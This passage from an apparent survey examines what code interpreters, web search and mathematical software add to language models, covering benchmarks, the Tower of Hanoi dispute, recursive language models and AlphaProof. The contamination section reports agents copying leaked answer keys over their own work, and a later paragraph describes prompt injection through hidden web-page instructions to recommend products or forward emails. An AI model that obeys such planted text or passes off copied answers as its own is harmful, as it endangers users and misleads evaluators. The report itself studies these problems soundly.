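The model with the interpreter was ahead at every value of k. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the gaps at 256 attempts amount to two problems in one year and three in the other. The Omni-MATH result is more informative because it covers 512 problems. The interpreter model solved about 79 of them (15.4%) that the text-only model never solved in 256 attempts, and failed on about 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model did solve. Training a model to use a tool changes how it works, so it may lose some problems even though it can always leave the tool alone. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with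 Tools* (2026) notes that adding tool use to an already strong reasoning model "is not straightforward", because training has to reshape largely settled behaviour.

An interpreter can also help with problems that don't amount to a calculation. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1 (purely abstract) to 5 (a direct application of a textbook algorithm). The interpreter's advantage was largest on the most algorithmic problems, but it was still about 9 percentage points at 256 attempts on problems rated 2.5 or lower.

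Lin and Xu's transcripts suggest how code can help with such problems. One question asked for the largest constant λ that satisfies a condition on the roots of certain cubics. The model found a candidate, √3, from a simple case, used short programs to compute the roots in several other cases, and then turned to an algebraic argument that no smaller value was needed. Another question asked how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers up to 100, allow a polygon with m sides of one length and n of another to fit into a certain circle. The model reduced the geometry to an equation and used a program to test all 10,000 pairs, which gave 940. The search replaced the insight that a polygon exists exactly when one of the numbers is at most 5 and the other at least 7, which gives the same count by hand (2 × 5 × 94 = 940).

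However, the gap between the two models combines the effect of the tool with the effect of training. The model with the interpreter had been through reinforcement learning, while the text-only model in the pass@k test was the original Qwen3-8B. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only model by reinforcement learning but did not use it for this test. They chose the original model because Yue and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning in text mainly improves pass@1, and that the original model overtakes the trained one at high k. If that holds here, the difference in training distorts the comparison most at k = 1 and least at k = 256.

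*Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) made a fairer comparison, with a text-only model that had also been trained with reinforcement learning. In six comparisons, the model with tools led by 0.9 to 5.7 percentage points at pass@8, while Lin and Xu had found gaps of 7.8, 15.3 and 17.2 points. The newer paper presents its result as support for Lin and Xu, and both did find an advantage for tools. The smaller gaps suggest that training accounted for a good part of the original gap, although the models and training methods also differed.

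The same experiments show that an interpreter does not replace long reasoning. The text-only model, which reasoned at length, scored 69.2% at pass@1, while a model trained with the ReTool method to reason briefly and run code scored 23.3% on the same test.

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models to judge other models' answers, using the same data with and without code execution. The judges that could run code were more accurate when assessing reasoning and whether an answer followed instructions, but slightly less accurate on ordinary conversation and safety.

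*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same tools available each time. In one category of questions that required retrieving information, with 64 attempts at each question, the trained model solved 81% and the original 77%. The training did not change the results on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The retrieval figures do not apply directly to code, but the results fit the view that training with a tool mostly improves the use of that tool.

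### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 the Tower of Hanoi puzzle became central to an argument over whether tool use should count in tests of reasoning. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks in order of size. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. The number of moves M(n) is therefore 2M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2^n − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 20 take 1,048,575.

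Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, had no tools and had to list every move. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall sharply at 7 or 8 disks and dropped to near zero as more were added. Near the point where they failed on each puzzle, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens to spare. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference, even though the models then only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble with exact computation and do not develop problem-solving skills that generalise.

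*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The puzzle had 7 disks and needed at least 127 moves. The model's first 22 moves were correct, but on the 23rd it put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It then made more illegal moves and, at move 63, wrote that all the disks had arrived.

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and blamed the design of the tests. Lawsen says Claude Opus wrote most of it. At about 10 tokens per move, writing out a solution for 15 disks takes some 328,000 tokens, about five times the limit of 64,000. Lawsen instead asked several models for a Lua program that would print the solution. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. He also noticed that another of the puzzles, River Crossing, has no solution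 for six or more pairs of people with the boat that Shojaee and colleagues had specified, so the models had been marked wrong on unsolvable cases.

Lawsen was right about River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version. They point out that the models mostly failed much earlier, at three pairs, where 11 moves are enough. The token limit is a poor explanation for the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, because eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that the models choose to stop, since one wrote that it would leave off "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, so the models had not simply decided to save space. Random sampling was not the main cause either, because DeepSeek-R1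 still collapsed at eight disks when they set it to always pick the most probable token.

The models could write a program for the puzzle but could not reliably carry out its steps in text, and the two sides disagree about what this implies. Shojaee and colleagues hold that tools make a system more helpful and raise its scores but do not improve its reasoning. They compare a tool to software that solves integrals for a student in an exam meant to test whether the student understands the method. Lawsen replies that listing thousands of moves tests typing, and that the short program is better evidence of understanding.

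Neither test is conclusive. The recursive solution is a standard textbook exercise, so a model may have reproduced it from memory. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge this and say that tool use would be informative where the algorithm is not already known. They also question how a model that cannot follow a sequence of steps could write complex code. In Lawsen's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at the steps but still wrote the program, which is evidence against a general rule that a model must be able to do the first to do the second.

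The definitions of general intelligence in the first section differ in the same way, since Hendrycks and colleagues ban tools on some items and OpenAI's charter does not. The exact number of disks matters less, because these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

A system can also make up for a model's unreliable steps without an interpreter. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a Tower of Hanoi task of over a million moves without a mistake and without a program that computes the solution. It divided the task into very small pieces for separate model calls. To have a 50% chance of finishing 20 disks unaided, a model would have to make fewer than one error in about 1.5 million moves. The harness supplied that reliability, but it needed a great many model calls to do something that a few lines of code do almost instantly. The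 method is more interesting for long tasks that nobody knows how to program.

### Inputs longer than the context window

The examples so far have short inputs and long computations. Often, though, the input itself is too long for the model to copy. One library call can solve a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, but a model that had to copy the million coefficients into its program would use up a context window of a million tokens. For inputs this large, the program has to read the data directly rather than through the model.

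Recursive language models, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in December 2025, apply this idea to text. The harness stores the user's whole prompt as a variable in a Python session, and the model receives only a short description of it, such as its length and opening words.

1. The model writes code that inspects part of the stored text, searches it or cuts it into pieces.
2. The code can call a language model on each piece, inside a loop if necessary, and save the answers in new variables.
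3. The harness runs the code and shows the model only a shortened version of anything it prints.
4. The model writes more code in the light of this, and the cycle repeats until it has put its answer in a variable reserved for that purpose, which the harness returns to the user.

The answer is also a variable, so it too can be longer than the context window. The loop in step 2 lets the model start thousands of requests with three lines of code. In an ordinary system where a model delegates tasks to copies of itself, it has to write out every request, so it can make only a few. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the recursion as a stack of frames. Each subproblem gets its own context, the model has access only to the current one, and only the answer goes back to the level above.

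Zhang and colleagues tested the design with GPT-5, which had a context window of 272,000 tokens, and used the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls that handled pieces of the input. They compared the design with GPT-5 alone and with compaction, which repeatedly summarises what the model has read to make room for more. The CodeQA benchmark contains questions about large collections of code. BrowseComp-Plus requires combining facts from a few of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires classifying almost every entry in a long list and totalling the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires finding the pairs of entries that meet a condition.

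| Task | Input (tokens) | GPT-5 alone | Compaction | Recursive design, no sub-calls | One level of sub-calls | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

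The OOLONG-Pairs input would fit into GPT-5's context window several times over, yet GPT-5 alone scored close to zero. The obstacle was the amount of work, since a list of 1,000 entries contains 499,500 pairs, far too many to go through one by one in text. A system with code can have a model classify the 1,000 entries and then use a loop to process the pairs. Compacting the input into a summary does not help, because the summary discards details the task needs.

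When the answer lies in a few places, most of the gain came from keeping the text outside the context window. On BrowseComp-Plus, the recursive design scored 88.0 without any sub-calls, and OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 with the documents in a file. On OOLONG-Pairs, OpenCode with a file scored only 4.8. Sub-calls therefore matter mainly when a task requires a judgement about every part of the input. Even for such tasks, the evidence is limited because OOLONG-Pairs has 20 questions and OOLONG has 50. With another model, Qwen3-Coder, one level of sub-calls lowered the CodeQA score from 66.0 to 56.0.

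The evidence that deeper recursion is worthwhile is also mixed. GPT-5 improved on OOLONG-Pairs with every added level. However, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that deeper recursion led to redundant sub-calls, badly formatted output, long delays and a steep rise in token use. The difference may be partly due to how well each model has learned to manage the process. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a larger model working this way on unrelated tasks, its scores rose by a median of 28%.

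The code in such a system combines results exactly, but the results still come from a language model and can be wrong. If the model classifies 1,000 entries with 99% accuracy, about 10 labels are wrong. Those 10 entries appear in nearly 10,000 of the 499,500 pairs, and code that loops over the pairs processes the affected ones without raising an error.

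## What does web search add, and where does it mislead?

Web search gives a model information from outside, which a code interpreter does not, so the model can answer questions that computation alone cannot. But that information can be wrong, and search also makes test scores harder to interpret, because the model may already have known the answer or may find the test's answer key online.

### Facts in the weights and facts on the web

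A model can recall a fact from its weights immediately, but the fact has no source or date attached and cannot be newer than the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives May 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, so its knowledge was already more than seven weeks out of date when Anthropic released it on 24 July. Greater knowledge does not eliminate errors either. Anthropic found Opus 5 more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but slightly more likely to make false factual claims. This can happen if the newer model attempts questions that the older one would have declined.

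A fact from the web comes with a URL, so a reader can check it. But the search engine has to rank the right page highly enough, and the model has to recognise the page as relevant and read it correctly.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests models on 335 questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the test was built. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With a search engine, a page reader and a Python interpreter, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%. An interpreter cannot supply recent facts, so nearly all of the gain depended on web access.

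### The steps of a search

In the simplest systems, a program fetches passages once and the model answers from them. In an agentic search, the model chooses what to look for next after each result, a skill that reinforcement learning can improve. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two basic operations. A "search" sends a query and returns a ranked list of links with short excerpts. A "visit" opens one of those pages and extracts the relevant text.

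One question in *LiveBrowseComp* asks for the name of a software product with a security flaw. The name comes from a term connected with labour. A health agency whose acronym is also an English question word published a report on that subject about three years before a total solar eclipse in North America. The developer is Canadian and has a nest-building bird in its name. A search might go like this:

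1. **Form a query.** The model already knows that the agency is the World Health Organization (WHO) and that the eclipse was in April 2024. It searches for a WHO report from about 2021 on work.
2. **Read.** The results point to a report on long working hours. The model opens it to confirm the subject and the date.
3. **Revise the query.** The model now searches for Canadian software with "work hours" or "work time" in its name.
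4. **Compare sources.** A product called WorkTime looks right. The model checks the developer on the company's website and the flaw in a public database of vulnerabilities.
5. **Stop.** Every clue matches, so the model answers "WorkTime". Otherwise it would continue until it ran out of budget, which in these tests was 250 steps or 256,000 tokens.

The first step relies on facts stored in the model's weights, and a model that lacked them would need extra searches. Deciding when to stop is also difficult, because the model gets no confirmation during the search that its answer is right. If it stops at the first candidate that fits most of the clues, it may give a wrong answer backed by several genuine sources.

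### BrowseComp

OpenAI published BrowseComp, the best-known test of agentic search, in April 2025. Its 1,266 questions cover subjects such as history, science, politics and entertainment. A typical question asks for a place of learning that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003, along with other clues. Thousands of institutions fit any one of these clues, so finding the right one can take hours. Checking a proposed name against the clues is quick, though, and a grader only has to compare a short answer with the reference.

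According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the people who wrote BrowseComp's questions checked that AI systems of the time could not answer them, testing ChatGPT with and without browsing and an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's own search agent. Scores have since risen close to the maximum. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 91.5% for Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. In a test reported in *LiveBrowseComp*, people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried, using only web search and spending at least two hours before they were allowed to give up.

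These scores come from more than one set-up. *LiveBrowseComp* used its own fixed set of tools (search, page reader and Python) and measured 72.1% for GPT-5.4 and 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 83.7% for a single agent and 86.6% for several agents working together.

### Answers the model already knew

A model can do well on BrowseComp without finding much through search. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models on BrowseComp without any tools, giving each four attempts per question. On average, the models got 26.1% of the questions right at least once, and the best, MiniMax M2.5, got 44.5%.

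The models then searched a fixed collection of documents from which the researchers had removed everything that supported the right answers. The average fell to 6.2%, much lower than with no search at all. MiniMax M2.5 fell to 8.0%. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents often guess an answer from memory, use search to confirm it, and struggle when they find no confirmation.

This test was harsher than an ordinary failed search, because some of the remaining documents looked relevant but did not contain the answer. Wrong answers and admissions of failure also receive the same score. A user may well prefer an agent that reports finding no evidence to one that sticks with a lucky guess.

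The search records support the conclusion more directly. In more than half of the queries, the key information came from the models' own reasoning rather than anything they had retrieved. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

Models have no advantage from memory on recent questions. All 11 models scored lower on them than on BrowseComp, by 13.8 to 35.8 percentage points, while people did about equally well on both (31% and 30%). The models' ranking also changed. GLM 5.1 scored higher than DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp (68.0% against 51.4%) but lower on the recent questions (33.9% against 37.6%).

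However, eight of the 11 models still beat the human rate of 31% on questions they could not have answered from memory. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the researchers discarded any question that a person solved within 30 minutes. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents can only confirm what they already know.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

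Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a better guide than BrowseComp to how much tools help with difficult academic questions, because it tests expert knowledge and reasoning rather than the ability to find things. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote its 2,500 questions, which cover more than 100 disciplines. In July 2025, Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported results from Grok 4's developer, xAI. The model scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them. Grok 4 Heavy, a version in which several agents work on each problem, scored 44.4%.

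Two models from 2026 also have published scores in both conditions. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests, gives the figures for Claude Mythos Preview. *HLE With Tools*, a page that collects published scores, quotes DeepSeek's figures for a version of its V4 Pro model.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Gain as a share of questions missed without tools |
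|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4 | 38.6 | 13.2 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 | 30% |

Mythos Preview gained fewer points than Grok 4, but it had missed fewer questions to begin with. As a share of the questions each model had missed, the two gains are almost the same. All the figures come from the developers.

"Tools" usually means search and code together, so these gains do not measure the effect of search alone. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview web search, a page reader and code execution. The harness also compacted the context every 50,000 tokens, which let the model use up to 3 million tokens per question.

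Two studies better isolate the effect of search because they switched off only the search. Wang and colleagues tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent, on 149 HLE questions about medicine and related sciences. It scored 15.4% without search and 24.8% with it, a difference of 14 questions. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found that search roughly tripled the HLE score of Perplexity's agent Sonar Deep Research. Search made almost no difference on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Search therefore seems to help most when the agent lacks a published fact, which on a public test may be the answer to the question.

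### When the answer key is online

Developers often publish benchmarks with their answers, and other people copy them to websites and forums. An agent may find one of these copies while working on a question, a problem researchers call search-time contamination. Han and colleagues describe a case in which Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and gave the copied answer instead.

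Han and colleagues at Scale AI ran three Perplexity agents on HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of it from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. This happened on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA questions. When they blocked Hugging Face and reran the agents on the contaminated questions, accuracy fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole HLE score is only about half a point.

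Answers could also leak from sites other than Hugging Face, so Han and colleagues restricted the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release. HLE and SimpleQA scores were lower than with unrestricted search but still well above those without search. Losing access to leaked answers may explain part of the drop, but the restriction also removed legitimate newer pages. It relied on page dates, which are sometimes missing.

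Wang and colleagues looked for leaked answers on any website, using six sets of medical questions. A second language model judged whether the pages opened by the agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, contained the answer. On MedMCQA, an older set of Indian medical entrance questions, the pages contained the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. The agent's provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before such a page appeared and 79% of the time one step later.

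The effect on overall scores is less clear. Wang and colleagues estimate from the HLE questions that scores are inflated by up to 4%. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions but 20.8% on those where its search results contained no link to a dataset host or examination site. However, it found an explicit answer for only three of the 149, which could add at most two points. The rest of the gap may exist because the questions without such links were harder. On MedMCQA and one other set, the agent did better on the questions without such links.

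Frequent leaks do not always raise a score by much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. Yet its score was only slightly higher with search (99%) than without it (97%). Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers, had no leaks on the same questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on a test built from PubMed papers.

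Blocking known copies of a test does not always hide the answers. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that some benchmarks use past bugs from real software, so an agent with internet access can look up how programmers fixed them.

Developers now block known sources and search the transcripts for leaks, although some still get through. An improved check of Claude Opus 4.6 found 11 BrowseComp questions that a multi-agent system had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The system still got eight right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. A similar check lowered the model's HLE score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. Changes of this size matter for close rankings, but they are far too small to explain the 8 to 17 points that models gain on HLE with tools.

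### Poor sources, false citations and planted instructions

Search can also mislead when no answer key is involved. Soon after Grok 4 came out, users and news outlets reported that it often looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, whose company xAI built it, when they asked about abortion, US immigration law or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Scientific American describes these reports but gives no figure for how often this happened. A model may quote such opinions accurately and still have chosen a poor source for a disputed question.

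A model can also misread a good source. Wang and colleagues noticed that websites sometimes listed the options of a multiple-choice question in a different order from the test. This could lead the agent to choose the wrong answer at first, but it often corrected itself after another step or two.

Citation errors are harder to notice. A model generates both a claim and the link beside it as text, and the basic tool loop does not ensure that the page supports the claim. The link may lead to a real page on the right subject that doesn't contain the specific figure. Agents that choose an answer from memory and then search for support seem especially prone to this. BrowseComp does not reveal such errors because it grades only the short final answer. To find them, a person or another program must open each cited page and compare it with the claim.

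Some pages are written to deceive the agent. Because the model receives both the page and the user's request as text, it may mistake a sentence on the page for an instruction. A page might contain hidden instructions for any AI assistant to recommend a certain product or forward the user's emails. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the agent can only search, the likely result is a bad answer, but an agent that can also send email or make purchases could do more harm. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 resists such attacks better than Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and web browsing. Requiring the user's approval for emails and purchases can also limit the damage.

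### Access and understanding

Most of the evidence suggests that search gives a model access to information, but the ability to use that information comes mainly from the model itself. In *LiveBrowseComp*, all 11 models had the same tools and limits, but the best scored about one and a half times as high as the worst. The models also did not use most of the supporting evidence their searches returned. On HLE, Mythos Preview scored 18 points higher without tools than Grok 4 did with them.

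The distinction is not absolute, because a retrieved page can explain a method as well as state a fact. A model that retrieves an explanation of an unfamiliar statistical test may then apply the test correctly to new data. But it must first interpret the explanation correctly, which search does not guarantee.

One model can also be better than another at finding information but worse at answering hard questions. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-6 Astra scores four points higher than Claude Fable 5 on BrowseComp but nearly seven points lower on HLE with tools (57.2% against 63.8%).

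## What does mathematical software add?

Mathematical software supplies results that come with a guarantee, unlike a search engine, which may return false information. The guarantee covers only the formal problem that the software receives. The language model usually has to write that problem and may write it incorrectly.

### What each kind of software guarantees

The equation x² = 2 shows how the main kinds of software differ. A computer algebra system, such as Mathematica or SymPy, manipulates symbols by exact rules and returns both solutions, √2 and −√2. A numerical solver starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Starting at 1, it returns about 1.41421356 and does not indicate that a negative solution exists. A logical solver looks for values that satisfy a list of conditions. If the conditions are that x² = 2 and that x is a whole number between −100 and 100, it reports that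 no value satisfies them.

A proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof that a person or another program has written. To prove that √2 is not a fraction, for example, the person or program writes out the argument in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier theorems. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

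Mathematical tools differ in how strongly they guarantee their answers. An algebra system normally returns an answer without a proof, and a simplification such as x/x = 1 ignores the case x = 0. A numerical solver gives an approximation and may miss solutions. Anyone can check a logical solver's solution by substitution, and many such solvers can also output a certificate that no solution exists, which another program can check. A proof assistant gives the strongest guarantee, but only after someone has found a proof and written it out in full.

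Mathematical software does not check that the formal problem matches the original question. Suppose a customer pays $60 for a coat after a 25% discount and asks what it cost before. A model might try to undo the discount by adding 25% and send the algebra system 60 × 1.25. The system would correctly return 75, but the original price was $80, the solution to 0.75p = 60. The model could catch the mistake by applying the discount to $75, which gives $56.25 instead of $60, but it would have to think of this test and set it up correctly.

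### GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha

*Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) examined how well GPT-4 handled this translation in the summer of 2023. Wolfram Alpha combines an algebra system with large databases of scientific and geographical facts. Davis and Aaronson wrote 105 original problems before trying either plug-in, ran almost every problem in a new chat, and read all the output themselves.

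Of these problems, 32 were numerical questions with arbitrary details, such as the angle between Sirius and the Sun as seen from Vega. Another 53 required no calculation, and several of these asked what an astronaut on the Moon would see during an eclipse. The last 20 were numerical questions that someone might ask out of curiosity. *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (Davis, 2024) repeated the test with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length.

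| Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 arbitrary numerical | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| 53 without calculation | 30.7 | 34.2 | 47 or 48 |
| 20 numerical, of wider interest | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |

Random guessing would score 22.6 on the 53 questions without calculation, so GPT-4 did only moderately better than chance on them. The 2023 scores include partial credit. Davis reports that o1-preview answered 48 of these 53 questions correctly, but he lists six wrong answers. The score of 24 he gives it on the first set includes two problems on which he describes small errors.

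Many of GPT-4's failures occurred at the interface between the model and the software. On one sorting problem, it made 40 unsuccessful calls to Wolfram Alpha for the date of the Hundred Years' War and then stopped, although it can give the date without any plug-in. On another problem, Wolfram Alpha returned the right distance in metres, but eight further calls failed to convert it into astronomical units. When an exact probability came back as a fraction with more than 1,500 digits in both the numerator and the denominator, GPT-4 could not estimate its size and did not request a decimal value.

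GPT-4 also misjudged when to use the software. It once sent Wolfram Alpha the formula F = m × a to solve for F and got back "a m". It often did algebra itself that the software would have done without error. In a problem about compound interest, GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha wrote a short loop and got the right answer, while GPT-4 with Code Interpreter worked through each year in text and got it wrong.

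Davis and Aaronson were confident that either plug-in made GPT-4 much stronger, but they did not measure the gain because they ran few tests on GPT-4 alone. They also mention SciBench, a larger test from the same summer, in which GPT-4 performed worse when it was asked to write Wolfram code. SciBench used its own prompts instead of the official plug-ins.

o1-preview's scores suggest that the model was the main limit. Without Wolfram Alpha, o1-preview more than doubled GPT-4's score on the hardest set. OpenAI had disconnected Wolfram Alpha when it stopped supporting plug-ins in April 2024. Davis does not state whether o1-preview could run code. When asked to count lunar eclipses, it listed dates that it attributed to a NASA web page but that did not match NASA's, so it probably could not open the page. The problems had been online for a year, though Davis doubts that this affected the results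 much.

Its remaining mistakes were mostly ones that better software would not prevent. It calculated a satellite's path without allowing for the Earth's rotation, and it treated two positively charged nuclei as attracting each other. Wolfram later connected its software to ChatGPT in other ways, including through a custom version of the chatbot, but Davis's repeat test does not cover these.

### AlphaGeometry

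AlphaGeometry, the system from the first section that pairs a language model with a symbolic engine, avoids most of the translation problem because its input is already in formal notation. Google DeepMind published it in January 2024. The engine runs first, and the model suggests an addition to the diagram only when the engine gets stuck.

A simple example of the division of labour is proving that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC with AB = AC.

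1. The engine applies its rules to the given facts and does not reach the goal.
2. The language model proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now has BD = DC, and the triangles ABD and ACD also share the side AD. All three pairs of sides match, so the triangles are congruent.
4. The angles at B and C are therefore equal, and the search ends. On a harder problem, the model would propose another point and the engine would run again.

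The engine alone would never have added D, because it works only with points already in the diagram. Infinitely many points could be added, so trying them all is impossible, and choosing well takes something like intuition. A poor suggestion wastes time but cannot lead to a false theorem, since every deduction comes from the engine.

Few olympiad proofs exist in a form a computer can read, so the developers had the engine generate proofs. It drew random diagrams, deduced whatever it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. About 9 million of the 100 million generated proofs needed points that did not appear in the statement of the theorem, and those points became examples of useful constructions.

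On 30 olympiad geometry problems, the deduction engine solved 14 by itself and 18 with human-written rules for adding points. With the language model it solved 25, close to the average of 25.9 for a human gold medallist. GPT-4 alone solved none. The contribution of each part is unusually clear here, but the design depends on an engine that can deduce nearly everything except the missing constructions, and few areas of mathematics have such an engine.

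### AlphaProof

The proof assistant Lean covers far more of mathematics than a geometry engine does. Developers had used proof assistants to train models before AlphaProof. OpenAI's prover, for example, learned from formal statements of increasing difficulty and solved two problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, applied this idea on a much larger scale.

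A proof in Lean is built from tactics, instructions that replace the current goal with simpler ones. To prove that n(n + 1) is always even, for example, an induction tactic replaces the goal with two others: the case n = 0, and the step from n to n + 1. AlphaProof's network proposes tactics, and Lean either applies them or returns an error. A search program explores the resulting tree of goals, and a proof is complete when no goals remain. Training then makes the network more likely to propose the tactics that succeeded, with a higher reward for shorter proofs.

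In the reinforcement learning described earlier, the checker had to be given the right final answer. Lean can check a proof without one, even if nobody has proved the statement before. AlphaProof's developers therefore needed only problems, and they used another model to translate about a million of them from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm in training because AlphaProof could still learn from proving or disproving the mistranslated statements.

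Mistranslation matters a great deal in an exam, so people translated the six problems of the 2024 olympiad by hand. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A newer version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Contestants have nine hours in total, but the systems took up to three days on some problems.

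### Gold medals without Lean

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its language model had solved five of the six problems in the 2025 olympiad, enough for gold. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. According to a post in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025), OpenAI's model used no code, no internet and no Lean, and had about as much time as the students. The programmer Simon Willison calls the absence of tools the most notable thing about the result.

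The tests differed from the students' exam. Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* points out that such systems often write several solutions and submit the one they rate best, which students cannot do. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisers could not validate the methods, the amount of computing or whether people had helped. The models were also unreleased, and in a parallel test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, o3 and other models then on sale produced no completely correct solutions.

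Systems that wrote their proofs in Lean reached about the same level that year. Seed-Prover, from ByteDance, fully solved four of the problems during the contest and a fifth afterwards. Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, solved five. Both failed on the sixth problem, as did the models working in ordinary language.

By mid-2025, language models therefore did not need a proof assistant to find olympiad proofs, though a checker may still have supplied some of the rewards in training, which OpenAI did not describe in detail. Lean made the finished proofs easier to check. Human experts had to read the plain-language proofs line by line, whereas for a Lean proof someone only had to confirm that the formal statement matched the exam question. This saves little work on six problems, but it saves more as the proofs get longer and more numerous.

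### From olympiads to open problems

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, needs no human graders because its problems ask for a number or another definite object that a program can compare with the known answer. In May 2026, Google's AI co-mathematician scored 48% on Tier 4, the hardest part. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a version of the set that Epoch had corrected in the meantime.

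These scores do not show how much mathematical software helped. The problems and the systems both differed, and Epoch's standard set-up gives models a Python interpreter, so a FrontierMath score normally comes from a model that could run code. A model can also reach a correct answer without a correct proof, by finding a pattern in small cases and extrapolating from it.

Open problems have no answer key, so solutions must be checked another way. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems, and published the attempts. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) says that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". By August, the company was adding formal proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. According to Quartz,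 all ten came with Lean proofs that contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step.

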